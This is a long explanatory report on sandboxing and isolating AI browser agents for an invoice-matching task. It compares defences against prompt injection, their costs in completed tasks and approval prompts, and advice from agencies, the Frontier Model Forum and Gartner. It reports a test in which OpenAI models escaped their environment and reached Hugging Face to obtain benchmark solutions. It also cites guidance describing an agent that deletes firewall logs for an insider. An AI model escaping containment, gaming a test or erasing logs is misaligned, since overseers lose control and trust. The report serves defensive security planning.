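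Logging creates a similar exception, since a company may use an outside supplier to store records of what the agent does. Hawk doesn't let researchers add the domains of Datadog and Sentry, the two logging companies it uses, to an agent's allowlist. METR probably forbids this because an agent that can contact those domains could also write to other customers' accounts.

Even when logs go to the right account, they may contain invoices that the agent has read, so the company has to protect the logs as carefully as the invoices. Logs can also spread an attack if they contain a malicious prompt and another agent reads them. A similar risk arose after Anthropic's phishing exercise, when staff shared the successful prompt in the company's internal chat and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent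 picked up the text.

### Watching the agent and cutting it off

Strong isolation can make an agent harder to watch. Companies often install security software that monitors every program on a computer, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. The NCSC wants organisations to have both, with tamper-proof records of the agent's actions and the sandbox's network traffic. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement about the test incidents that relying on detection alone after an incident would not be enough.

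The NCSC also says that an organisation should always be able to halt an agent immediately, and that stopping the AI process may not be enough. A program that the agent started may keep running afterwards. The company would therefore close the sandbox's network connections and cut the agent off from its model, then revoke the agent's token at the finance application in case an attacker has a copy. Someone would still have to check the matches the agent had already recorded.

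## What isolation costs in finished tasks, approvals and time

Limits that stop attackers also block some legitimate tasks, which someone then has to do, approve or wait for. Researchers have measured these effects for only some of the designs, mostly on mock websites. Their figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many invoices the contractor's agent would match.

### How many tasks agents still finish

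Zverev and colleagues ran MicroNet's 56 harmless tasks five times with each model and defence. With SPIDES, the agent completed 67.1% to 86.1% of them, depending on the model. The overall rates below are averages of the study's results for two groups of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
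| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |

SPIDES lowered task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points on the first three models. It seems to have raised completion on Opus 5.5, but for a reason that has little to do with isolation. The provider's safety filters blocked the undefended model on some tasks when it read documents containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the documents from the main model.

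SOPGuard finished about as many tasks as the undefended agent because it hides nothing from the agent and the researchers approved every request during the harmless runs. If the approvals had depended on a contractor who was away, some of those tasks would have had to wait.

UCM reduced task completion the most because its planner receives only short answers, such as a number or a date, about hidden content. In the 41 tasks whose steps didn't depend on what the agent read, GPT-5.6 Terra finished 34% with UCM and 84% with no defence. Letting the quarantined model return free text that stayed hidden from the planner raised the rate to 69%, so most of the drop came from restricting the answers rather than from hiding the content.

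Prismata appears to reduce task completion less, but the agent in that test finished few tasks even without it. Villa and colleagues measured a fall from 29.9% to 26.6% on WebArena, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Under attack, the average completion rate rose from 4.5% to 23.0% with Prismata, because malicious pop-ups no longer distracted the agent.

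These figures imply that Prismata would finish more tasks overall if more than about 15% of tasks contained such pop-ups, since it loses 3.3 points on clean tasks and gains 18.5 on the others (18.5*p* > 3.3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tasks with pop-ups). Few people meet attacks that often. Most users would therefore finish slightly fewer tasks with Prismata, and their reason to use it would have to be the damage it prevents.

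Cautious labels can also remove controls that a task needs. GPT-5.4-nano, the model that made the fewest dangerous labelling errors for Prismata, withheld about 17% of the page elements that a human expert would have left available.

Meng and colleagues report no task completion rate for ceLLMate, but they do report mistakes that would stop a task. When a request named one website, GPT-5.1 chose the wrong set of sites in 14 of 205 cases, usually by leaving out the site the task needed. The user can correct this before the agent starts. ceLLMate also rejects requests that name no site, such as "purchase a coffee maker". To have it match this month's invoices, the contractor would have to name the webmail, the finance application and the portal.

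### Delay and running costs

ceLLMate adds little delay. Its developers timed 11 page loads on GitLab, which took 13.93 seconds in total without it. With a sitemap of 100 entries the total rose by 7.25% to 14.94 seconds, and with 300 entries by 15% to 16.02 seconds. Even the larger figure is about a fifth of a second per page, which a user would hardly notice while waiting for the model to choose its next action. The test covered only navigation, so it doesn't show how much time ceLLMate loses when it slows down rapid actions to check an order total.

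Designs that call extra models take more time and money. Over 20 WebArena tasks, Prismata raised the combined duration of all model requests from about 1,650 seconds to 4,130. Many of the requests run at the same time, so the user's wait would grow by less than that. The estimated bill rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and would have been $2.92 higher if Prismata didn't reuse labels when a page structure repeats.

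SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42. Zverev and colleagues calculated these figures from September 2026 list prices without discounts for repeated input, so real bills could be lower. The extra cost is small compared with the cost of a few minutes of the contractor's time.

A remote browser adds delay because clicks and screen images have to travel between the server and the laptop. An agent running on the server avoids this delay, and only the contractor watching it sees the lag. An agent running on the laptop would wait at every step, but if each round trip took 0.1 seconds (an illustrative value), 200 steps would add only 20 seconds.

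Delay is likely to bother people more than agents, because a person scrolling through a ledger expects the page to keep up with each small movement. Streaming the page as video also requires a steady connection, and some isolation methods don't support every page. The company should test its own finance application over a contractor's home connection before choosing a product.

### When current products ask for approval

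Chrome prompts users about sensitive sites and password-manager logins. According to Parker, the agent also "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment, message or other action with consequences, and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

The list check follows a fixed rule. The third trigger is less certain, because it depends on detecting that an action has consequences. Recording a match in the finance application may or may not qualify, so Chrome might ask about all 40 of the contractor's invoices or none.

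Coding agents started with a stricter rule. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read files without asking, but it needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Products also differ in how long an approval lasts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish approval of a single action from permission that lasts for a session or longer. Longer permissions reduce the number of prompts, but an attacker could reuse them.

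An approval prompt also has to give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and linked 31 of them to uninformative approvals. Prompts usually show the command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A browser prompt for permission to move data from webmail to the finance application is similarly uninformative if it omits the invoice number and the amount.

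### Why fewer approvals can mean weaker protection

Approval requests averaged 1.84 per completed task with SPIDES and 0.22 with SOPGuard. SOPGuard's lower figure is not a clear advantage because the two systems do not stop the same attacks, and SOPGuard never interrupts an attack that stays on one site.

SOPGuard can also request approval more often than SPIDES on harmless tasks. In 25 runs of a task that compared a discount on one site with a price on another, SOPGuard made 33 requests. SPIDES made nine, all in four of the runs.

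To compare the designs fairly, Zverev and colleagues added approval requests to each one until all gave the same guarantees. With at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES finished more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model. SPIDES needs fewer approvals because it hides risky content until the agent needs it, while SOPGuard's agent reads everything at once and then needs approval for most of its later actions.

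All of these results assume the study's ideal user, who never misjudges a request, so they overstate how well any system that relies on approvals would perform in practice. A real user would refuse some genuine requests, which would lower task completion, and approve some malicious ones, which would raise the attack success rate.

The modified version of UCM blocked every attack without asking for approval, but doing without the user's judgment meant that it finished fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model. The difference was between 7 and 14 percentage points on GPT-5.6 Terra and the three Claude models.

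### Approving by habit

The best evidence on how people answer permission requests comes from coding. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

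Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts and so make up more of the later results.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Still, the testers caught 13.6% of attacks, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them.

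Suppose that 100 attacks on SPIDES each led to an approval request. The ideal user would refuse all 100. Users who did no better than the testers would refuse about 14 and let 86 through. (The comparison is illustrative, because judging a shell command differs from judging a click on a web page.)

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding routine human review would have stopped only six more in this test, for a total of 943. The classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

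Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, so the user starts to see approval prompts just when the agent is behaving unusually.

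Requiring fewer approvals also seems to save time. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But those customers chose the mode, and teams with more routine work may have been more willing to adopt it.

Products should be careful about learning from users' past answers to approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that someone may approve the same action repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than trust in the agent. A product that treats those approvals as a preference would remove the prompt because the user had stopped reading it. Refusing can also add work, because agents tend to look for another route, and the contractor may soon have to judge a second request with the same purpose.

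### Asking fewer and better questions

Isolation can also reduce approvals. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. Without the sandbox, every command needed approval because any command might damage something. Inside it, Claude Code could read files and change those in the working folder without approval, while network access stayed blocked by default.

By contrast, SPIDES and SOPGuard request approval whenever an action would cross one of their boundaries. A limit reduces approvals if it makes a whole class of actions harmless, but adds them if a legitimate task repeatedly has to cross it. The contractor's task, for example, has to cross the boundary between webmail and the finance application for every invoice.

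An agent can also ask for approval of larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect attacks, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The contractor's agent could propose all 40 matches in one list, with the amounts, bank details and any differences beside each, and record nothing until the contractor had approved the list.

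Users would then give separate approval only for actions that are hard to undo. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) lists sending mail, posting, paying and transferring money among the irreversible actions that browser agents routinely take. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should show whether the user could reverse the action.

Experienced Claude Code users have moved towards supervising in this way on their own. They auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Such supervision depends on the person watching being able to tell when the agent is going wrong. The contractor might notice the agent opening an unfamiliar website, but a false match would look like any other step.

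### Logins, blocked visits and upkeep

When every task starts without logins, the contractor has to spend time signing in. For example, signing in to webmail and the finance application once each working day, at an assumed one minute per login, takes 40 minutes over 20 working days. The agent also can't start a task at night or while the contractor is away unless the company accepts the risk of a saved login.

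A cloud browser may not reach the login page, because some sites block automated visitors or connections from data centres, or show a puzzle to check that the visitor is human. If the supplier's portal did this, the contractor would have to fetch the statements by hand or move the agent back to the laptop, where it could access more.

Labels and lists need maintenance as long as sites keep changing. A ceLLMate sitemap needs an update whenever a site adds an operation or changes an address. If a rule depends on a total shown on the page, moving that total can break the rule, so Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give such elements permanent names. GitLab documents about 190 operations that programs can use, while Meng and colleagues' sitemap for GitLab covers 51.

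With SPIDES, an incorrect label can also cause needless approval requests. Labelling a hypothetical finance application with 30 kinds of page by hand would take about 30 hours at the pace of Prismata's expert, and a redesign could make some of the labels obsolete.

Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability. For example, if suppliers start sending invoices in a new format, the contractor may have to wait for the company's technical staff to add a tool for it.

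### How people get around the limits

People who find the prompts tiresome often turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had turned off prompts for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. About half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any code.

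Letting agents act without asking has caused damage. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had done this. Some had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports come from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

Anthropic says the same thing happened at Gusto, one of its business customers, which adopted auto mode because engineers tired of permission prompts were bypassing the checks entirely.

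A contractor on an unmanaged laptop can go further and use a different agent. If the approved one asks for 40 approvals and can't open half of the invoices, a personal browser extension signed in to all 12 accounts will look attractive, and the client company would probably never know. Using the extension would bring back all 156 flows. A slightly looser limit may therefore protect the company better than a strict one if it keeps the contractor on the approved agent. The company can at least ask contractors which tasks that agent fails to finish.

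### The costs for the contractor's task

Approving an agent's work carefully can take nearly as long as doing the work. Suppose the contractor has 40 invoices and needs 90 seconds to match each one by hand, or an hour in total. Glancing at each approval prompt for five seconds would take just over three minutes but would miss a forged invoice. Spending a minute comparing each invoice with its entry would take 40 minutes, so the agent would save only a third of the time.

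SPIDES could require approval more than once per invoice. If webmail and the finance application are on the trusted list and the planner reveals an invoice to itself, every later click on either site needs approval, including the click that opens the next email. The average of 1.84 approvals in MicroNet is therefore a poor guide to this task. Starting each invoice in a new context would avoid some of the extra approvals.

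The table compares each limit with the 156 flows in the contractor's everyday browser. The flow counts follow from the 12 signed-in sites and the portal in the hypothetical example. The approval counts are illustrative. They include one request for each transfer of invoice data into the finance application, but exclude logins and the prompts a product would show anyway.

| Limit | Flows removed, of 156 | Work it prevents or leaves to the contractor | Approvals added for 40 invoices (illustrative) |
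|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browser | 156 | The whole task, since webmail and the finance application need a login | 0 |
| Separate profile with webmail and the finance application | 150 | Any task that needs one of the other ten accounts | 0 |
| The same profile with a dedicated finance account | 150 | Also changing bank details and approving payments | 0 |
| Agent Origin Sets, with writing allowed only in the finance application | 154 | Searching the mailbox and clicking through the portal, so the contractor opens 40 emails | 0 |
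| SOPGuard in the everyday browser | None outright, but writing data from one site into another needs approval | Nothing, as long as the contractor answers | At least 40 |
| ceLLMate, with permission to read three sites and record matches | 154 | Following a supplier to a new billing site, or anything else outside the chosen policies | 1, before the task starts |
| SPIDES, with correct labels on all the trusted sites | None outright, but some need approval once the agent has read an invoice | Running code in a page | At least 40 |
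| Remote browser with the finance application only | 154 | Collecting the invoices, so the contractor uploads 40 files | 0 |
| Narrow tools on the company's server, without `run_code` | 154 | Invoices in formats that the tools can't read | 0 |

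## Who recommends isolation and for which work

Since December 2025, government agencies, an association of AI developers and the research firm Gartner have published advice on which work companies should give to AI agents. They disagree about whether isolation makes an agent fit to handle sensitive data, such as the client company's accounts.

### What six government agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with two agencies from the US and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives that may be less risky, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. For example, the client company might ask suppliers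 to enter their own invoices in the finance application, which would leave the agent with less to match.

The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "sensitive", but they ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Recording a match rates fairly well on reversibility because someone can undo it. The ledger is harder to call non-sensitive because it contains suppliers' prices and bank details.

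One of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios resembles the contractor's task. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A dedicated account for the contractor's agent would have the same weakness, because the logs would show that the agent recorded a match but not whether an attacker had steered the agent.

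The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend dividing systems into segments, so that one agent's failure doesn't spread, and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. Agents should have no write access to logs, and their credentials should expire when the job ends. A central service should check their permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct only when the agent started.

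The guidance also says that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Its examples include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. It covers agents in general, so a company has to work out how to apply it to browser profiles, cookies and open tabs.

Some of these measures seem unnecessary if organisations give agents only low-risk work. For instance, the agencies advise human approval for high-stakes actions. They also say that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies may expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than they recommend, or they may regard the restriction to low-risk work as temporary. Their conclusion supports the second explanation, because there they tell organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency "until security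 practices, evaluation methods and standards mature".

### Australia's advice after agents escaped a test

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued further advice on 24 July in response to a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended environment. According to the agency, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software hosted by OpenAI, gained internet access, and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution to their benchmark test.

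The agency still recommends isolating agents and strictly controlling how systems interact. It adds other layers, such as minimal permissions, monitoring and human approval, so that security doesn't depend on one barrier. It also notes that OpenAI deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. An agent that matches invoices would have much less reason to look for a way out of its sandbox, but the client company should still plan for the sandbox to fail.

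The July advice is more permissive about which work agents can do. It tells organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, then expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as their confidence grows. It also asks for human approval of sensitive actions, which implies that agents will perform some. But the Australian Signals Directorate also urges organisations to read the stricter May guidance, so it evidently hasn't withdrawn that advice.

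### What the AI developers' association advises

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, published the brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026. The brief recommends many of the same measures as the government agencies, including sandboxes, limits on network connections and minimal access. It also mentions the logged-out mode that some developers offer.

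The brief recommends combining deterministic controls with probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that look for attacks, but advises against relying on detection alone for security while research on prompt injection is still maturing.

For higher-risk work, the brief discusses a rule that forbids any agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This combination, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", makes an attacker much more likely to obtain the private data.

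The contractor's agent has all three when it runs in the everyday browser. It reads the company's accounts and strangers' emails, and it can send email. The company could remove the ability to send email by running the agent on the company's own server with the four narrow tools, none of which lets the model write a message or choose a web address. The task would then roughly satisfy the rule. But the rule protects private data much better than it protects the accuracy of the company's records, because the agent can make a false match without communicating with the attacker.

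The Frontier Model Forum says that users who are more skilled and more tolerant of risk are better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes purposes, and it does not restrict agents to low-risk work. It repeatedly warns that limits on access make agents less useful. For example, permissions that expire after each task would hinder an agent that updates a calendar every day.

The forum's members sell AI agents, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise that strict limits would make agents less useful. But the task completion rates for UCM and SPIDES showed that this loss of usefulness is real. The brief also acknowledges that human approval may create an illusion of oversight.

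### NIST's unfinished work on agents

Many organisations base their security rules on frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Waters (2025) reports in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that in August 2025 NIST announced plans for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. These overlays would adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls for federal systems, to AI, including autonomous agents.

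NIST later asked the public whether its existing frameworks need additions for agents, on matters such as deployment limits and monitoring. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was that NIST should extend these frameworks rather than build a separate one for agents.

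Companies that already follow NIST's frameworks would probably find an extension cheaper than a new set of rules. The six agencies, which have no such financial interest, also recommend managing AI risks within established security frameworks. Under this approach, the client company's ordinary rules for accounts, networks and suppliers also apply to the agent. Those rules can help the company restrict the agent's account, but the company still has to decide whether the agent should handle the invoices at all.

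### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The research and advisory firm Gartner went further than any of these bodies in its December 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. It said heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. Gartner defines an AI browser as a browser with a sidebar that can summarise or otherwise work with a page, and with the ability to navigate sites and complete tasks.

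Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the report's reasons. Isolation would help with only some of them:

- **Prompt injection.** Separate sessions and site limits would reduce the damage.
- **Stolen credentials.** A phishing site could trick the agent into giving away a login. A credential broker that checks the site's address would help.
- **Data sent to the cloud.** The browser sends company data to the AI service that runs the model. A separate profile limits how much the agent can send, but the service still receives whatever the task requires.
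- **Mistakes.** The agent might book the wrong flight without any attacker being involved. Isolation can't correct its reasoning.
- **Skipped training.** Employees might have the agent complete their security training for them. This is a problem of supervision more than of browser security.

Dennis Xu, a Gartner analyst, explained the advice in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. Once the products become more secure and reliable, he would let companies run pilots with employees who understand AI well. The pilots should include only low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or critical applications. Employees should watch the agent and stop it if it behaves strangely. According to the report, organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to block AI browsers for longer.

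Xu also suggests experimenting with tools that a company already trusts, such as Microsoft Edge for a company that stores its data with Microsoft. That may reduce concern about who receives the data, but it doesn't limit what the agent can read. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Edge's Copilot read every open tab.

### The argument that a ban drives use out of sight

Critics of Gartner's advice argue that a ban won't stop people from using agents. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and companies should instead assess the AI service behind each browser.

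Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* argues that employees already paste confidential documents into chatbots in ordinary browsers, and that a browser ban would not remove the AI features in Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom. A company that blocks the AI browser Comet might therefore feel safer while most of the risk remained. The article recommends software that monitors and protects agents, and names six suppliers.

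This shows that a browser ban is incomplete, but a ban may still be useful. An employee who pastes a document into a chatbot discloses only the document they chose, whereas a hijacked agent in a signed-in browser can look for more documents, open other accounts and make changes. The article treats the two risks as much the same and gives no figures on how many employees evade bans.

The objection is strongest on unmanaged devices. A company can block AI browsers on the laptops it manages, but it can't stop a contractor from installing one on their own laptop.

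### Whether Gartner has changed its position

Gartner's statements about agents in general have since moved closer to those of its critics. InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), a Greek news report from May, says Gartner doesn't consider blocking or severely restricting agents a long-term solution. Employees without approved tools are likely to turn to unapproved ones, so management knows less about where company data goes.

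Gartner also criticised companies that either lock agents down completely or trust them fully. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* describes the four levels that Gartner proposes instead:

1. **Observe.** The agent reads defined data sources and shows its results only to the person who asked.
2. **Advise.** It drafts or recommends actions, and a person carries them out.
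3. **Act with approval.** It can change data or send messages, but only after a person approves each action.
4. **Act independently.** It works within set limits, while people review exceptions and logs.

Controls become stricter at each level. The contractor's agent would be at the third level if, with approval, it recorded matches itself. The company could move it down to the second by having it list the matches for the contractor to record.

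None of this withdraws the advice on browsers. The title of the December report said "for now", so Gartner can recommend blocking one immature kind of product and oppose a permanent ban on agents without contradicting itself. Its June 2026 conference included advice on securing agents "before they go rogue", but the announcement didn't mention a change in the browser advice (Gartner, 2026). A company that relies on the December report should ask Gartner whether it still applies, particularly since Atlas, one of the two browsers Xu named, no longer exists.

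### The kinds of work for which people recommend isolation

The most established use of isolation is for contractors and personal devices, where the advice comes from both officials and vendors. The UK government's older guidance on personal devices favoured displaying information over storing it, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns about unauthorised applications on such devices. Gartner (2025) recommends enterprise browsers where installing security software would be inappropriate for privacy or maintenance reasons, and mentions remote and third-party work. This advice all aims to protect company data from the device, so it does not establish that an enterprise browser would contain an agent.

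Companies have been slow to adopt these browsers. In April 2025, Gartner estimated that fewer than 10% of organisations had one and predicted that 25% would by 2028. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* cites a later Gartner guide, which estimated adoption at about 10% and repeated the 2028 forecast. Adoption would have to grow much faster than it did between the two estimates to meet that forecast. Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* promotes the same guide, which lists Google as a representative vendor.

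Controlled browsers for employees who paste data into AI services are recommended mostly by companies that supply such products. Stuttard (2026), a director of the technology supplier Duxbury Networking, argues in *How enterprise AI browsers are redefining security* that these browsers let companies see and govern how employees use AI. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* calls the company's own extension, which can monitor copying and pasting, "essential" if employees use agentic browsers despite a ban. Neither piece gives test results. Data protection authorities may have rules on what employees can paste, though not necessarily on browser isolation.

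Official support for isolation is clearer against untrusted websites. CISA included browser isolation in its 2023 guide to defending against malicious advertisements, but that advice concerns harmful code. For planted instructions, the six agencies advise filtering what an agent reads and having it consider how much to trust each source.

Administrators' accounts are the most dangerous ones to share with an agent, because they can change other people's access. A researcher at the UK's NCSC has said that administrators should not work from personal devices at all. The joint guidance describes an agent with broad rights to install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Running that agent on a separate machine wouldn't prevent this if its account could still delete the logs. The agencies advise requiring a person's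 approval for any request to delete logs.

In regulated work, much of the specific advice comes from developers and professional bodies. Anthropic advises against using its Chrome extension to manage financial accounts or on pages with regulated health data. This advice deserves some weight because it discourages use of Anthropic's own product. ICAEW, the accountants' body, advises organisations to restrict their agents' access to the open internet. Gartner predicts that finance and health companies will adopt agents more cautiously, InfoCom reports. Financial and health regulators may have issued rules that apply to agents, so a company in either sector should check with its own regulator.

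The May guidance and the Australian advice are both written partly for government departments. Neither sets a separate standard for them, so the same limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks applies to departments and companies.

The table lists only some of the documents found. It over-represents national agencies and largely omits regulators and countries outside the English-speaking world.

| Body | Date | Kind of work | Measure advised | Commercial interest |
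|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partners | May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Segmentation, minimal rights, approval of high-impact actions | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate | July 2026 | Lower-risk tasks first, then others | Isolation with several other layers | None |
| NCSC | August 2026 | Agents at several levels of risk | Layered isolation, and a disconnected environment for the riskiest work | None |
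| CISA | 2023 | Browsing that exposes staff to malicious advertisements | Browser isolation | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | June 2026 | Agents generally, including some sensitive uses | Sandboxes, network limits, and avoiding the "lethal trifecta" in higher-risk work | Members develop AI models and agents |
| Gartner, on AI browsers | December 2025 | All company work for now | Block, then pilot on low-risk tasks | Sells research and advice |
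| Gartner, on enterprise browsers | April 2025 | Personal devices and third-party work | A secure enterprise browser | Sells research and advice |
| Gartner, on agents | May 2026 | Agents generally | Stricter controls for more autonomous agents | Sells research and advice |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Financial accounts and regulated health data | Do not use its Chrome extension | Sells the extension's service, so the advice limits its own product |
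| ICAEW | 2026 | Organisations that use agents | Restricted access to the open internet | Represents accountants |
| Palo Alto Networks | Undated | Staff who use agentic browsers despite a ban | Its own browser extension | Sells the extension |

Vendors can have a commercial interest both in warning against AI browsers and in promoting them. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) cites Gartner's advice to block AI browsers while promoting the company's own browser, in which agents can work, so a warning about other companies' products can also serve as an advertisement.

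### Whether isolation makes sensitive work acceptable

Taken literally, the six agencies' advice rules out the contractor's task even if the company isolates the agent well. Isolation can lower the task's risk, but the supplier prices in the ledger are sensitive no matter which machine the agent reads them on. The Frontier Model Forum's brief would leave the decision to the company, which could accept the remaining risk.

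The best argument for allowing such work is that isolation limits the damage even if an attacker controls every decision the agent makes. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026*, Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne argues that enforced limits on damage, along with monitoring, would make adoption safer. She also believes that agents work too fast for people to supervise each action. Even with these protections, using agents can still be too risky for some kinds of data. In the same article, Tim Chang of Thales, another security supplier, says some of his customers decide not to deploy agents where they have no answer yet.

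The six agencies urge caution mainly because companies can't yet verify how secure an agent is. Existing tests may give different results after small changes in wording, and they cover only some of the conditions agents meet in real use. The agencies consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" when tests have such gaps. The evidence for SPIDES has similar limits, since its developers built and labelled the test websites themselves.

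Isolation also does little about mistakes and attacks within the permitted task. It lets a company close most of the routes by which secret data could leave, but a well-isolated agent can still make harmful errors. For example, an agent that approves payments can approve the wrong one, so its work is sensitive even if every payment is public.

Keeping the work with people also has risks, since the contractor might accept the same forged invoice. None of these bodies compares how often people and isolated agents make such mistakes, so the advice to keep sensitive work with people rests more on caution than on measured results. Caution is still reasonable, because one planted instruction could affect all 40 matches before anyone noticed.

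A company can narrow the disagreement by changing the task. It could copy the invoice numbers and amounts into a separate file, leave out the bank details and replace the suppliers' names with codes. The agent would suggest matches from the file, and the contractor would record them in the finance application. Since the agent would not write to any site, cross-site flows would fall from 156 to zero. The work would also come much closer to what the agencies describe as low-risk and non-sensitive, though the amounts might still be confidential.

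The contractor would then have to record 40 matches by hand, which would take ten minutes at 15 seconds each. Someone would also have to prepare the file or write a program to do it. The contractor could still approve a false match by trusting the agent's list, a risk ITPro mentions in describing Gartner's second level.

Gartner wants to wait for proven safeguards, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants autonomy to grow only as assurance improves, but neither specifies a test or an acceptable failure rate. The client company would have to set its own condition for ending the wait, such as a month in which a second person checks the suggested matches, including some for forged invoices that the company planted.
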